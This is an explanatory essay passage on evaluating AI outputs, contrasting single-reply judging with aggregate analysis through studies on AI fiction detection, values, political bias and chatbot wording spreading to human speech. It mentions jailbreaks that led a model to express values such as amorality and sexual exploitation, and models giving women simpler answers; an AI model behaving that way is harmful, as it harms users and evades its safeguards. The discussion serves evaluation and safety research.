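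Reading a sample one response at a time may also miss rare failures. If a failure happens once in 100,000 replies, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of containing one. But an automatic judge can check every reply as the model produces it, and the company can stop a dangerous one before the user reads it. This doesn't work when the problem is a skewed frequency, because there is no particular reply to stop.

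Studies of private logs set minimum group sizes to protect users, and these would exclude a single disastrous conversation. Huang and colleagues list the exclusion of rare interactions as one of their study's limitations.

Opposite errors can also cancel out, so a model that is too cautious with doctors and too accommodating with teenagers may have an ideal average. *The Personalization Trap* guards against this by reporting both the models' accuracy and a *flip rate*, the share of answers that change when the model has a user profile. If, out of 100 answers, a profile turns five right ones wrong and five wrong ones right, accuracy stays the same but the flip rate is 10%. The flip rate needs a baseline too, because some answers may change when a model gets the same question twice without a profile.

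These are reasons to report more than the average, such as the spread, the extremes and separate results for each group. But these won't help with a failure that happened only once. To find that, somebody or something has to read the response.

### Discovering a pattern and recognising it

Many people who have read a lot of AI fiction would probably now suspect that a story about a lighthouse keeper called Elias was written by AI. The first such story gave no reason for suspicion, because readers had to see many stories to learn how often the name and the job recur. Once they know this, they can recognize the pattern in a single story.

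Similarly, Russell and colleagues needed 600 stories to find their questions and 52,434 others to train the StoryScope program, but it can now classify one new story at a time.

The program works by combining weak clues. In the data, the narrator explains the theme in 77% of AI stories and 52% of human ones, so finding this in a story multiplies the odds of AI authorship by only about 1.5. AI stories also more often have no subplots, a protagonist whose choices drive the ending, and emotion conveyed through the body. If these four clues were independent, finding all of them would multiply the odds by about 6.6, turning even odds into an 87% probability of AI authorship. The clues surely overlap, which would lower the figure, but the program has hundreds of them to use.

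Training on a collection seems to matter a great deal. Three programs trained on the raw text of the stories had a macro-F1 of at least 99.7%. Binoculars, a detector not trained on these stories, scored 55.9%, not far above the roughly 45% a program would get by always answering "AI". But Binoculars also works differently from the other programs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

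Publishers already act on judgements about single texts. Russell and colleagues report that Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* in March 2026 after an assessment that about 78% of it was AI-generated.

This weakens the case for aggregate analysis less than it may seem to. The program identifies a story as typical of AI, but that doesn't show that the story is flawed or that the model writes the same kind of story for everyone. Differences in treatment are even harder to recognise. Even a researcher who knows that women get more stories with heroines can't tell from one such story whether the user's name influenced it.

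*Values in the Wild* combined the two methods to study rare values. Undesirable values such as "dominance", "amorality" and "sexual exploitation" each occurred in less than 0.16% of the subjective conversations, or fewer than about 500, and most occurred in about 0.01%, or roughly 30. Huang and colleagues found that particular tasks were common among these conversations, which suggested possible *jailbreaks* (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). They passed the cases to Anthropic's safety teams.

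Each stage depended on the one before it. The machine coder labelled conversations one by one, the totals showed which labels were rare and which tasks they shared, and the safety teams could then investigate those cases. The same labels would be almost useless for estimating how often Claude expresses amorality, because a coder that raised a false alarm once in 10,000 conversations would produce about 30 false cases. That error rate is acceptable for finding leads, because a false alarm takes some of an investigator's time, while a missed jailbreak may stay in use.

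The case doesn't show that single-response judging would have missed the jailbreaks. An ordinary safety filter might have flagged the same conversations, and Huang and colleagues don't compare their method with one. The advantage of their method is that nobody had to describe the jailbreak in advance.

### A fair contest between the two methods

It is hard to find a study that applies both methods to the same responses and counts what each one finds. On political bias, the two have at least produced very different numbers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* defines several kinds of bias and measures them in responses to realistic prompts. According to The Decoder, these include favouring one side on an ambiguous topic and refusing political questions without good reason. OpenAI found political bias in fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses. In IssueBench, by contrast,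 GPT-4o-mini consistently took a side on 111 of 212 issues.

The two results are compatible. They concern different models, prompts and definitions, and the 0.01% is a share of all responses, most of which presumably have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1% of the political ones could be biased. But the two approaches could also give different results on the same texts. Judged alone, a favourable essay on reducing carbon emissions might pass as a reasonable answer, while a thousand such essays with hardly any criticism would count as a clear tendency.

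To compare the methods, researchers could assemble 20 collections of 500 replies each, alter 16 and leave four unchanged. They would remove most of the replies that mention family from four collections and every older character from another four. They would add many near-copies of the same plot to four more, and give users with women's names simpler explanations in the last four. They would also add one seriously harmful reply to each of 10 collections chosen from all 20.

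Three groups of judges would then look for problems:

- Judges in the first group would see one reply each and report anything wrong with it, and the researchers would add up their reports.
- Analysts in the second group would see a whole collection but have no more reading time in total.
- Judges in the third group would see one reply each, after learning which pattern to look for.

If the analysts found many more of the planted patterns than the uninformed judges of single replies, that would show that comparing replies helps to discover patterns. If the informed judges did much better than the uninformed ones, the hard part would be knowing what to look for. The unaltered collections would show how often each group reports patterns that aren't there. The analysts are especially at risk of this because they have 500 texts and can choose what to count. The harmful replies would test whether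 the analysts overlook serious harm in a single reply.

Each judge in the first and third groups must see only one reply. Somebody who reads 500 replies will remember the earlier ones and start comparing, even if told not to. Using a machine judge with a fresh session for every reply easily avoids this. The planted patterns might be easier to find than natural ones, so the researchers should also include some collections with patterns that earlier studies have documented.

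### Does a harmless-looking pattern matter?

The word "delve" is harmless to read, but early GPT models used it far more than people did. That makes it a good test of whether a skewed frequency in AI output can spread to people. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* examines its use in 824,634 podcast episodes. The researchers used recordings of unscripted talk because people speaking freely have to produce their own words, while writers may paste in a chatbot's.

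They first measured ChatGPT's preferences by having GPT models edit texts written by people and seeing which words became more common. Then they estimated how often speakers would have used each favoured word if ChatGPT had never appeared. They based each estimate on a weighted combination of other words that ChatGPT doesn't particularly favour, with weights chosen so that their combined use tracked the favoured word's use before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The estimated effect is the gap that opens after the release between the favoured word's actual use and the combination's.

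In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above the estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The rise was 32% in education podcasts, though this could more easily be due to chance, and 31% in business podcasts. It was only 9% in a general sample, and use fell slightly in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them by a clear margin.

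The use of "delve" rose and then fell. By April 2026, when the data end, it was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the general sample. The researchers suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it was known as a sign of AI writing, and that newer models also used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their earlier levels.

An experiment with 496 people gives stronger evidence that a chatbot's wording can change how people speak. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. Because the synonyms were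 assigned at random, participants' earlier habits can't explain the result.

So people can pick up a chatbot's habits without noticing. But the study measured only word choice, and saying "mug" doesn't commit a speaker to anything. People may defend a belief about family or money much more firmly than a choice between synonyms. The researchers leave open whether more consequential associations and ways of thinking spread the same way. The experiment also lasted a single session, so it can't show whether even the effect on word choice lasted.

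The decline of "delve" suggests that people can reject a pattern once they know about it. But a tendency to put autonomy ahead of convenience is harder to name and mock than a recurring word, so if awareness is what protects people, patterns in values could last longer.

Anthropic has not yet measured how Claude's expressed values affect the people who use it, but proposes asking users about their wellbeing, their trust in Claude and the quality of their decisions, then relating the answers to the values Claude expressed. However, users who prefer a cautious model may already be more cautious people. Assigning people to models at random would solve that problem, as it did in the picture game. To detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in people's own caution between Opus and Sonnet users, the study would need about 6,300 people per model, by the same formula that gave 109 conversations.

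Some patterns matter even if they never change anyone's mind. If a chatbot gives women less detailed answers than men, the women get worse help. A publisher that fills its list with AI stories will have a less varied list, even if every reader enjoys the book they bought. The concern about skewed values in advice depends much more on influence, because a user who would have chosen security anyway loses nothing from sound advice that emphasises it.
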